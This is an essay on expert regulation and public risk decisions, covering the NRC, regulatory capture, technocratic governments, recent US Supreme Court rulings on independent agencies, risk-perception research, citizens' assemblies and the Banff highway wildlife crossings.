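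The worst accident under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The commission estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray. No American commercial reactor has released a large amount of radiation since.

That record is good, but it's less conclusive than it looks. American reactors have run for very roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1975 (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). If large releases happened at an average rate of one per 1,500 reactor-years, the chance of none in 4,500 would be about e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5 per cent. So the absence of large releases only makes rates above that level unlikely. With 94 reactors, one per 1,500 would still mean a large release somewhere in the country about every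 16 years. To show that the risk is much lower, the commission has to rely on engineering analysis and near misses.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had suspected problems of this kind and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency then let it run until February 2002. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

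Other critics make the opposite complaint, that the commission regulated the industry almost out of existence. Until Vogtle 3 in Georgia started up in 2023, no reactor had gone from first application to operation under the NRC. But utilities' orders for reactors had fallen from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975 and two in 1978, before the commission could have had much effect. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly after the oil crisis, and high interest rates hurt projects that took a decade to build.

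Regulation added to costs, but it is hard to say how much. In a 2020 study of American reactors, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. Some of these soft costs may come from regulation, because a site needs more supervisors when inspectors can order work redone. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Vogtle's two new reactors cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate, even though the commission had approved their design and granted the licences early in construction.

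The deeper problem may have been that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no duty to count the deaths that a delayed reactor can lead to if a coal plant runs in its place. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. Elected politicians are better placed to correct this kind of error than the experts, who may be doing what the law requires.

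### Is capture common?

Davis-Besse looks like regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. If a rule takes $100 million a year from 50 million customers and gives it to five firms, each customer loses $2 and has no reason to study the rule, while each firm gains $20 million and can afford lawyers, lobbyists and campaign donations. Firms especially value rules that keep out competitors. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

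The board's later history doesn't fit the theory so well, because concentrated interests lost despite their advantage. In 1977 the economist Alfred Kahn became its chairman and began dismantling its controls, and the next year Congress opened the industry to competition over the objections of most large airlines.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that people allege capture far more often than they show it. Critics tend to find a rule that helps an industry and infer that the industry brought it about. Before accepting the charge, Carpenter and Moss want a defensible account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry acted to cause this shift. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation,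 from weak capture, where special interests reduce the regulation's benefits but it still does more good than harm.

The FDA shows why the standard matters. Large drug companies have tended to get faster approvals than small ones, which might reflect favouritism, but Carpenter has pointed out that it could also come from a regulator trusting applicants it knows. The evidence of capture is better at Davis-Besse, because the inspector general had documents and interviews about the reasons for the delay. It still supports weak capture at most, since hardly anyone would conclude that the public would be safer with no nuclear regulator.

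Carpenter and Moss's standard can miss capture, because an industry that influences a regulator through friendships and shared assumptions, as Weyl describes in finance, may leave no record of having done anything. A lack of strong evidence for capture is therefore only weak evidence that a regulator is independent. Still, by that standard, the usual inference that expert agencies cannot work because capture exists is much too hasty.

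### Cabinets led by technocrats

Central banks and drug agencies each govern a single field, but several European countries have asked non-politicians to lead the whole government. Duncan McDonnell and Marco Valbruzzi (2014) counted 24 governments with a technocrat as prime minister in European Union countries between 1945 and mid-2013.

The economist Mario Monti became prime minister of Italy in November 2011, days after the interest rate on the government's ten-year bonds passed 7 per cent. His ministers came from outside party politics. The lower house gave him its confidence by 556 votes to 61, and within weeks his government had raised pension ages and brought back a property tax on main homes. In 2012 it made dismissing workers easier, and parliament wrote a balanced-budget rule into the constitution.

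The pension reform also illustrated Dewey's point that the person wearing the shoe knows best where it pinches. Some workers had agreed to leave their jobs because they expected a pension soon, and the reform left them with neither. The labour minister, Elsa Fornero, herself an expert on pensions, put their number at 65,000, while the pension agency's estimate, which covered a wider group, was about 390,000. Parliament then had to pass a series of exemptions.

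Monti also needed the European Central Bank's help to end the financial crisis. Italy's borrowing costs were still above 6 per cent in July 2012 and fell steadily only after Mario Draghi, the bank's head, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Italy's reforms may have made that promise easier to give, but the central bank had the decisive power, and it was acting in its own field.

Silvio Berlusconi's party withdrew its support in December 2012 and Monti resigned. He then ran for election, and his coalition won less than 11 per cent of the vote. The Five Star Movement, which campaigned against the whole political establishment, won more than 25 per cent. Later governments softened Monti's pension reform but kept most of it.

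In Greece the former central banker Lucas Papademos governed for six months from November 2011. He secured a second international rescue and a deal in which private bondholders gave up more than half of what Greece owed them. At the election that followed, the combined vote share of the two parties that had dominated Greek politics for decades fell from 77 to 32 per cent. The recession and cuts had begun before he arrived, so it would be wrong to blame technocracy for the parties' losses.

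Both prime ministers still needed a parliamentary majority for every law. They had one while the parties wanted somebody else to take responsibility for unpopular decisions, but once an election approached, the parties had more to gain from opposing them. These cabinets show that experts can pass painful measures in an emergency, but not that they can govern for long without the public's consent.

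### Breyer's corps of risk officials

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, proposed a body somewhere between an agency and a cabinet. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he argued that Americans spent heavily on small risks while neglecting larger ones. He described a cycle in which public alarm about a hazard led Congress to write strict laws, agencies filled gaps in the science with cautious assumptions, and the resulting figures raised more alarm.

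One of his examples came from a case in his own court about a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. The site was a swamp, so no children played there. It was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. Burning the soil would have raised that to 245 days, at a cost of $9.3 million.

Breyer wanted a small corps of civil servants who would move during their careers between health and environmental agencies, congressional staffs and the White House budget office. They would compare risks across agencies and move money to where it would save more lives. His partial model was France's Conseil d'État, an elite body that advises the government and judges its actions. He hoped that prestige and protection from politics would attract able people and that good results would win the public's trust.

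This addresses a weakness in single-field agencies. Such a corps could have compared nuclear power with coal, which the NRC had no reason to do. But the comparisons depend on reliable numbers. In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling examined a widely used table of what regulations cost per life saved, which Breyer had drawn on. Many of the most expensive rules in it had never taken effect. Others looked expensive largely because the table discounted future lives. At 10 per cent a year, preventing a death in 20 years counts as preventing only 0.15 of a death today. Discounting lives is a moral choice, and readers of the table could easily miss that anyone had made it.

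One objection on democratic grounds is that Congress had chosen to be strict about particular hazards, and a corps that moved money elsewhere would be overruling that choice. Some voters may also care who bears a risk, not only how many people die. Breyer answered that Congress and the courts would keep their authority over the corps. But the more they used that authority, the less insulated the corps would be. A single corps would also spread its mistakes across every agency it coordinated, because its members would have had the same training and career.

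### How secure insulation is in American law

American courts have made it much harder to insulate experts. Under a doctrine from the 1984 case *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Judges now decide what an unclear law means, though they may still listen to an agency's experts, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. The change probably matters most when an agency applies an old law to a hazard that the law's drafters had never heard of.

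The second change made it easier for the president to dismiss experts. In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. The Supreme Court sided with him by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld such protections. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that commissioners use that power when they make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies. It concluded that the president must therefore be able to remove them at will.

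Chief Justice Roberts also made the practical argument that freedom from the president does not lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance", because it often leaves officials more subservient to Congress. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, described William Humphrey, the commissioner behind the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman with ties to the timber industry, which the FTC had investigated, and his main qualification seems to have been party loyalty. Gorsuch suggested that expert commissions disappointed their founders because politicians still chose the members and policy nearly always involves trading one value against another. Both points are sound, but the example of one commissioner appointed in 1925 is weak evidence about today's nuclear engineers.

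In dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that the other safeguards depend on protection from removal. A president can defeat a rule that requires members from both parties by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut short a fixed term by firing the member who holds it. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two of its five commissioners left. Sotomayor listed the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence, and Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, reported that critics shared this concern. President Trump had already fired an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

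The ruling formally covers only the FTC. But dozens of agencies have similar protections, and the president can probably now dismiss their members at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, leaving in place a lower court's decision against her, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*.

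The Federal Reserve is the exception, for now. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the justices ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook could stay as a governor, because the president had not given her proper notice or a hearing before trying to remove her over allegations of mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) treats the decision as upholding the governors' protection. But as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out, the majority did not define "cause", so a president could try again with better procedure. The exception also rests on a comparison with the early Banks of the United States. The law professor Lev Menand questions this comparison because those were banks, while much of the Federal Reserve Board's work is regulating banks.

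Congress still has other ways to limit a president's control over a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. But an agency that can't assemble enough members can't act against a danger. Expert regulation also doesn't always need protected commissioners. The president has always been able to fire the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, which ordered most of the lead out of American petrol.

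Congress may also find it hard to take back powers it delegated on the assumption that agencies would be independent. Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto a bill to reclaim them, so it would need two-thirds of both houses to pass.

An expert body without power over private parties, such as a panel that only investigates a hazard and publishes its findings, might still keep its members through a change of president. The Supreme Court left Congress free to set up independent agencies to assist with its own work, and it distinguished enforcing the law from gathering information. The boundary is uncertain, since Sotomayor's list of threatened agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters.

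## What expertise cannot decide about risk

Suppose a government has competent experts, protects them from politicians and industry, and asks them to choose between two policies. Under the steady policy, 100 people die every year. Under the gamble, each year has a 1 per cent chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, and otherwise nobody dies. Since 1 per cent of 10,000 is 100, both policies have the same expected toll, meaning the average number of deaths a year over a very long period.

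### The facts and the values in the choice

Over 30 years, the steady policy kills 3,000 people. The gamble has a 74 per cent chance (0.99<sup>30</sup>) of killing nobody and a 26 per cent chance of killing at least 10,000.

Part of the choice is factual. Experts can count the deaths under the steady policy and see within a few years whether the estimate of 100 was about right. The 1 per cent figure is also a factual claim, but testing it by experience would take far too long. If the true figure were 2 per cent, the gamble would kill twice as many people on average, yet there would still be a 55 per cent chance of 30 years without an accident.

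The rest depends on values. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths has no reason to prefer either policy. Someone else may think it worse to lose a whole town than the same number of people in scattered accidents, because the survivors also lose their neighbours, schools and livelihoods. A third person may prefer the gamble because it will probably kill nobody.

One way to express the disagreement is to say that a year with *n* deaths is as bad as *n<sup>a</sup>*, where *a* shows how much extra weight large disasters get. The badness of the gamble divided by that of the steady policy is then

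$$\frac{0.01 \times 10{,}000^{a}}{100^{a}} = 100^{\,a-1}$$

If *a* is 1, the gamble and the steady policy are equally bad. If *a* is 1.2, the gamble is about 2.5 times as bad, and if *a* is 0.9, the steady policy is about 1.6 times as bad. No experiment can find the right value of *a*.

When governments set safety limits, they judge how much worse big accidents are than small ones, a question engineering cannot settle. A Dutch guideline for the surroundings of hazardous plants tolerates an accident that kills ten or more people if its chance is at most 1 in 100,000 a year. For an accident that kills 100 or more, the limit is 1 in 10 million. An accident ten times as large must therefore be a hundred times as rare.

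Common moral views can also conflict, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 with the wish to share risk fairly and the wish to avoid disasters. Suppose that one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. Giving each an independent 50 per cent chance of dying seems fairer, and the expected toll is still one death, but there is then a 25 per cent chance that both die. People can escape the conflict by valuing fairness separately from the number of deaths, but then they have to say how many deaths they would accept for the sake of fairness.

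### Weinberg's trans-science

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can state in the language of science but that science can't answer. Whether the probability in the gamble is 1 per cent is one of these questions.

Weinberg's main example was low-dose radiation. A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, which was close to the yearly limit for people living near a nuclear plant, would raise the rate by half a per cent. He calculated that testing this directly at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would take about eight billion mice.

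He had the same difficulty with reactor accidents. To check directly that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million per reactor per year, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, which they can test. But they can't prove that they have thought of every way the reactor might fail.

Weinberg also applied the term to predictions of what a particular person will do and to choices about which research is most valuable. A letter in reply, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it can't answer yet. The distinction matters to a regulator because waiting for more research makes sense only if research could settle the question. Choices about value seem to be a third kind of question, since more facts may inform them but can't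 settle them.

Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where science ends, and that the public had a right to join the debate from there. He believed public scrutiny had made American reactors safer. Until shortly before he wrote, the Soviet Union, where the public had no such access, had built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells to hold in radiation after an accident. He admitted that an influential American advisory committee might explain the difference. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 was a different type, but it also lacked a full containment building. This fits Weinberg's view, but the two countries differed in so many ways that the comparison supports it only weakly.

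Engineers can sometimes make a trans-scientific dispute matter less. While scientists argued about the harm from the permitted amount of radiation, engineers designed reactors that emitted a hundredth of that amount or less. This works only where reducing the exposure costs little compared with arguing about it.

Deciding which questions science can settle can itself involve values. In *The Unravelling of Technocratic Orthodoxy*, van Zwanenberg describes a 1990s dispute over oilseed rape engineered to survive weedkiller. British regulators accepted that the crop might breed with wild plants and produce weeds that needed more spraying. They approved it anyway because they considered such weeds an "agricultural problem" and not environmental harm. Denmark, which was trying to keep farm chemicals out of its drinking water, objected. The two countries could have agreed on every measurement and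 still disagreed about what counted as harm. The European Commission overruled the objections, and several countries later banned crops it had approved.

### Starr on the risks people accept

If experts can't derive values from science, perhaps they can infer them from people's behaviour. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society uses trial and error to reach an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and dangers. Experts should then be able to infer from accident statistics what balance people accept.

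Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their estimated benefits in dollars and drew three tentative conclusions. People accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as living near a power station. The risk they accept rises with about the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also seem to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

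Starr's numbers are not very reliable. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to his data. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so there was no constant thousandfold gap between them. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no benefit figure for it. He also valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

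A deeper problem with Starr's assumption is that people who breathed the exhaust from leaded petrol "accepted" the risk in his sense, though most knew nothing about it and couldn't have avoided it. Otway and Cohen still thought that control over a risk, and the chance to avoid it, affect whether people accept it, and this part of Starr's finding is worth keeping.

According to Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Starr held that technologists in a democracy should measure risk but not decide how much is acceptable. They complain that AI developers now set those thresholds themselves.

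### Slovic on what people mean by risk

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and 15 risk experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power riskiest, while the business club ranked it eighth and the experts considered it much less risky.

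The experts' ratings followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year so closely that they seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. By that measure, the steady policy and the gamble are equally risky. Lay people's ratings followed annual deaths only loosely. They were predicted much better by how much dread a hazard aroused, how likely an accident was to be fatal, and how many people might die in an ordinary year and in a disastrous one.

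Lay people therefore seem to have cared about something that annual deaths don't measure. But they also disagreed with experts about the facts. Almost 40 per cent of respondents gave answers implying that nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. A government study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. That estimate left out cancers that would appear later, so the gap between the public and the experts was smaller than it looks.

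In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic argued that people also treat an accident as a signal. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm because people understand trains, while a small reactor accident can cause great alarm. That reaction can be sensible, because if experts called a failure almost impossible and it happens within a few years, their other estimates deserve less trust.

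Some ratings may not reflect considered values, though. Slovic, Melissa Finucane and others later found that people who read about the large benefits of nuclear power then rated its risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. Their overall feeling about the technology seems to have influenced how they judged both its benefits and its risks. The 1979 samples were also small, and the lay groups all came from around one city in Oregon.

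### Sunstein, Kahan and the correction of fear

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks much public fear is mistaken. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, neglect its probability when the outcome frightens them, and copy the fears of those around them. Breyer had made a similar complaint, as had Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi in *Risk Within Reason*. Sunstein proposed delegating more decisions to experts insulated from politics, who would compare each policy's costs and benefits.

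Some fears look like plain errors. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra road deaths over the following year. People who drove to stay alive had chosen the more dangerous way to travel, and correcting their mistake wouldn't have overridden any of their values.

Dan Kahan, a law professor, thinks many other disputes are different. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued that people's views on risk express their views on how society should be organised. In the survey of about 1,800 Americans they drew on, people who favoured equality and collective action tended to worry about pollution and nuclear power, while those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom worried less about these and more about gun control leaving people defenceless. If Kahan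 and his colleagues are right, experts who dismiss a fear as irrational may also be dismissing a view of the good society that voters are entitled to hold.

Kahan and his co-authors also suggested that the best defence of Sunstein's proposal was that cost-benefit analysis may spare a country some bitter conflict by hiding the fact that the law favours some ways of life over others. Kahan had made the same point in a 2005 blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*. The defence is backhanded, because the method prevents conflict only as long as people don't notice what it hides.

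Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural influence is one of the ways people make mistakes, not an alternative explanation. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews shape experts' assessments too, and that anyone committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss the public's assessments.

On questions of fact, Sunstein seems right. If two groups disagree about whether a waste store will leak, at least one of them is wrong, and explaining the error by culture doesn't make a leak any less harmful. But teaching people more may not remove such errors. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans, Kahan and others found that the people best at science and arithmetic were the most divided along cultural lines about climate change.

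Kahan and his co-authors have the better case about cost-benefit analysis. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million. Multiplying this by the expected number of deaths gives a cost of $1.32 billion a year for both the steady policy and the gamble. The analyst has set *a* to 1 without saying so. An agency could avoid this by publishing the full range of outcomes next to the average and asking the legislature how much extra weight to give a disaster.

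### Knowing better and the right to rule

Legislatures answer to voters, and the philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that most voters are fit to make such choices. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares them to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. The defendant could fairly object to that verdict, and Brennan thinks citizens can likewise object to a government chosen by uninformed voters. He therefore supports experiments with epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge. One version he suggests gives extra votes to people who pass a test. In another, everyone votes and takes a test of basic political knowledge, and statisticians estimate how the same population would have voted if it had been well informed.

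David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy", had already criticised the general argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He wrote, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation but can't perform it without consent. Estlund holds that political power needs a justification that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. He adds that a group chosen for its education may have unidentified biases that outweigh its knowledge.

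Brennan answers that voters have no better claim to be boss, since a majority also imposes its choice on people who never agreed to it. He thinks he needs to show only that incompetent people have no right to rule, not that knowledgeable people do. This is a fair reply to Estlund's slogan, but it doesn't justify giving knowledgeable people extra votes. A court that discharges a careless jury swears in a new one and makes it listen to the evidence, rather than giving extra votes to the jurors with degrees.

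Any test also needs right answers, so it could check whether voters understand that the steady policy and the gamble have the same expected toll, but not whether they have chosen the right value of *a*. And officials may abuse it, as they did in the American South, where literacy tests kept Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Brennan's statistical method removes much of the incentive to exclude people, but voters would have to accept a result that nobody had voted for.

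None of this rules out delegation, because the legislature has consented to it and can withdraw that consent. Cathrine Holst complains that critics of technocracy rarely say how much expert power is too much. Some people defend democracy on the grounds that public discussion leads to good decisions, and Holst asks them what follows if discussion among well-informed people leads to better ones.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore replied to this kind of challenge in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argued that a large and varied group can decide better than a small group of the ablest people, even if its members individually know less. She used Condorcet's theorem on majority voting, but relied more on a computer model by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004).

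In Hong and Page's model, problem-solvers look for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points. Each solver has its own three distances it can jump ahead, and it moves whenever one of those jumps lands on a higher value. When one solver gets stuck, the next carries on from there. Ten solvers picked at random scored about 94.5 out of 100 on average, slightly better than the ten best solvers, who averaged about 92.6. The best solvers tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

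The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the mathematics behind this result and its use as an argument for diversity. The model also assumes that every solver is competent enough to make progress and that everyone can see which of two solutions is better. Both assumptions often fail in disputes about risk. A group can't use someone's better idea unless it recognises that the idea is better, and people who weigh disasters differently will disagree about which policy is better.

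Landemore's argument works better for finding problems than for ranking solutions. Nobody knows in advance whose experience will matter. Monti's pension reform left workers with neither a job nor a pension, and a few of them might have spotted the gap before the reform became law.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is meant to give ordinary people the advantages of a jury. Organisers choose a small group largely by lot, cover members' expenses and often pay them a fee, and have them hear evidence over several weekends before they vote on recommendations. Polls, such as those on who should regulate AI, record what people think before they have had the chance to hear evidence in this way.

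Organisers usually select members in two stages. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, they wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,750 people volunteered. A computer then picked 110 of them to match the population in age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and type of area. Volunteers may care more about the subject than other people, so the organisers also matched the members to the public's level of concern about climate change. They couldn't match every trait that makes someone willing to give up several weekends.

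Experts have the most influence during the briefing. Good practice is to have an advisory group whose members hold opposing views choose the speakers, and to let assembly members question the speakers and ask for others. The organisers still decide what question the assembly will answer. An assembly asked how to make the gamble safer might never discuss whether to choose the steady policy instead.

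France's Citizens' Convention for Climate shows both the promise and the weakness. President Macron set it up after the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people worked on how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They split into five groups on subjects such as housing and transport. Specialists answered their questions, and lawyers helped turn their ideas into draft laws.

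The members produced 149 proposals but voted down a shorter working week, which suggests they didn't just approve everything put to them. Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected three at once, including a lower speed limit on motorways. Ministers and parliament weakened others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again to rate the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Macron's promise had probably raised their expectations beyond what any parliament would have delivered.

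Ireland had a better result on abortion, which is a dispute about values more than about risk. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge voted on the question, and 64 per cent of those voting supported allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then studied the assembly's recommendations, and in a referendum the next year 66.4 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The 99 citizens were not elected, but the referendum allowed voters to reject the change.

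The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collected nearly 300 examples of such bodies for a 2020 report, *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*. It had information on the results for only 55. In about three-quarters of those, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in about one in ten they carried out none. The true rate is probably lower, since a government that ignores an assembly has little reason to report on it. Counting recommendations also gives a minor change the same weight as a major one.

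Making the recommendations binding would raise the rate at which they are adopted, but would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. Voters can remove a minister who approved a dangerous plant, but not the members of an assembly that has already disbanded. Bergsma and Maussen, in *Can Public Distrust of Risk Regulators Be Overcome*, find a similar trade-off in American flood policy around Hurricane Katrina, between opening up decision-making and keeping decision-makers accountable. Leaving the final vote to a parliament keeps someone accountable, provided the parliament has to explain publicly why it rejected a recommendation.

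## How public demand produced wildlife crossings

Before a parliament can weigh experts' advice on a danger, someone has to persuade it to consider the danger. Defenders of public pressure say that ordinary people often do this by complaining until officials make some limited improvement. They often cite the bridges and tunnels that let animals cross busy roads. Researchers have measured the effects of these crossings unusually well.

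### Small steps and correction by results

The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagined an official setting policy on inflation. In theory, the official should rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy against them all. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complex problem. People disagree about the ranking, and often don't know how much of one value they would give up for another until they face a real choice. So officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current policy, choose one, see what happens and try again.

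An official who considers so few options may overlook somebody's interests. Lindblom answered that nearly every important interest has a watchdog, such as a trade association or a campaign group, which will complain and get the mistake corrected in the next round. He later became less confident about this and argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in the bargaining. Yehezkel Dror had objected in 1964 that small steps are good enough only if the present policy is fairly satisfactory and the problem isn't changing much.

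The philosopher Karl Popper defended gradual reform for a different reason. According to *Piecemeal social engineering*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, he argued that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict, so reformers should work by trial and error on a small scale. He also thought a sweeping reform changes too many things at once for anyone to tell which change caused which result. He wanted reformers to attack the worst existing evils, because people agree more easily about those than about what an ideal society would be like.

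Neither argument requires public pressure, since expert agencies can take small steps too. Two other political scientists help explain when the public gets involved.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) points out that the public and policymakers learn of focusing events, such as earthquakes and hurricanes, at almost the same time, so officials can't hide the problem. But a disaster doesn't produce a policy by itself. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more policymaking in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had already organised to press for earthquake safety.

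In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson asked who bears the costs of a policy and who benefits. Like Stigler, he thought an industry with a lot at stake organises more readily than many people who each have little at stake. A rule that would help everyone slightly at one industry's expense therefore usually needs a skilled campaigner to speak for the people who haven't organised, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. If the costs are also spread thinly across many people, hardly anyone has a strong reason to fight the proposal.

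Birkland's work suggests that people have to notice a harm, and Wilson's that some of them have to organise and that it matters who pays. To learn from a reform as Popper wanted, people must know what they are trying to change and check whether it worked. Lindblom's official also needs a remedy within reach. None of these writers drew up the following list, but together their arguments suggest six conditions for a public-driven fix:

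1. People can see the harm.
2. Someone can identify its cause.
3. Enough people organise to demand a change.
4. A workable remedy exists.
5. Someone pays for it.
6. Someone measures the results.

### The highway through Banff

Collisions with animals easily meet the first two conditions, because drivers see the carcasses and the cause is obvious. Huijser, Duffield and colleagues (2009), in *Cost–Benefit Analyses of Mitigation Measures Aimed at Reducing Collisions with Large Ungulates*, cite estimates of one to two million collisions with large mammals a year in the United States, and an older estimate of 211 human deaths.

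By the late 1970s, traffic on a busy stretch of the Trans-Canada Highway in Banff National Park, in the Canadian Rockies, was killing close to 100 large animals a year, according to Parks Canada, which runs the national parks. In 1978 another federal department, Public Works Canada, proposed widening the road from two lanes to four between the park's east gate and the town of Banff.

The proposal gave people something definite to organise around. The Environmental Assessment Review Panel (1979) produced six volumes on it, with contributions from the zoologist Valerius Geist and others. When the department wanted to widen the next 14 kilometres, officials held four days of public meetings in Calgary and Banff, recorded in the Federal Environmental Assessment Review Office's *Public meetings* (1982). Some later opponents spiked trees along the route in the hope of stopping the work, according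 to Hammer's *Reclamation, Trans Canada Highway Twinning, Banff National Park* (1996).

The opponents did not stop the project, and by 2014 the highway had four lanes all the way through the park. But the government approved the work in phases and attached exceptional environmental conditions, according to the paper *Environmental imperatives and the engineering interface*. In *Strategic highway improvements*, McGuire and Morrall (2000) describe fences and animal crossings as responses to harms that the environmental assessment had identified.

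It is hard to say how much of this came from public objections. Parks Canada had a duty to protect the park's wildlife, and highway engineers had their own reason to keep elk away from cars. The hearings probably made it harder to widen the road without protecting animals, but the government might have built some fences even without hearings.

Choosing the remedy took expertise. For decades, transport agencies mostly put up warning signs once a stretch of road had enough collisions. Huijser and colleagues reviewed about 40 ways to reduce collisions and found good enough evidence that 13 of them worked. They estimate that seasonal signs prevent 26 per cent of collisions and fences 86 per cent.

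Banff now has 82 kilometres of fenced highway, 38 underpasses and six overpasses, according to Parks Canada's *Wildlife crossing structures and research*. To choose sites for later crossings, scientists tracked animals by radio and by footprints in snow, mapped where vehicles had hit them, and modelled the likely movements of five species. They learned that grizzly bears, elk and deer prefer high, wide, short crossings, while black bears and cougars tend to prefer long, low, narrow ones. Because Parks Canada built in phases and has monitored the crossings since 1996, it could apply the lessons of one phase to the next, much as Popper recommended.

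### How researchers measured the fall in collisions

Parks Canada says collisions have fallen by more than 80 per cent overall, and by more than 96 per cent for elk and deer. Comparing collisions before and after fencing can be misleading, because the number of elk may have changed for other reasons.

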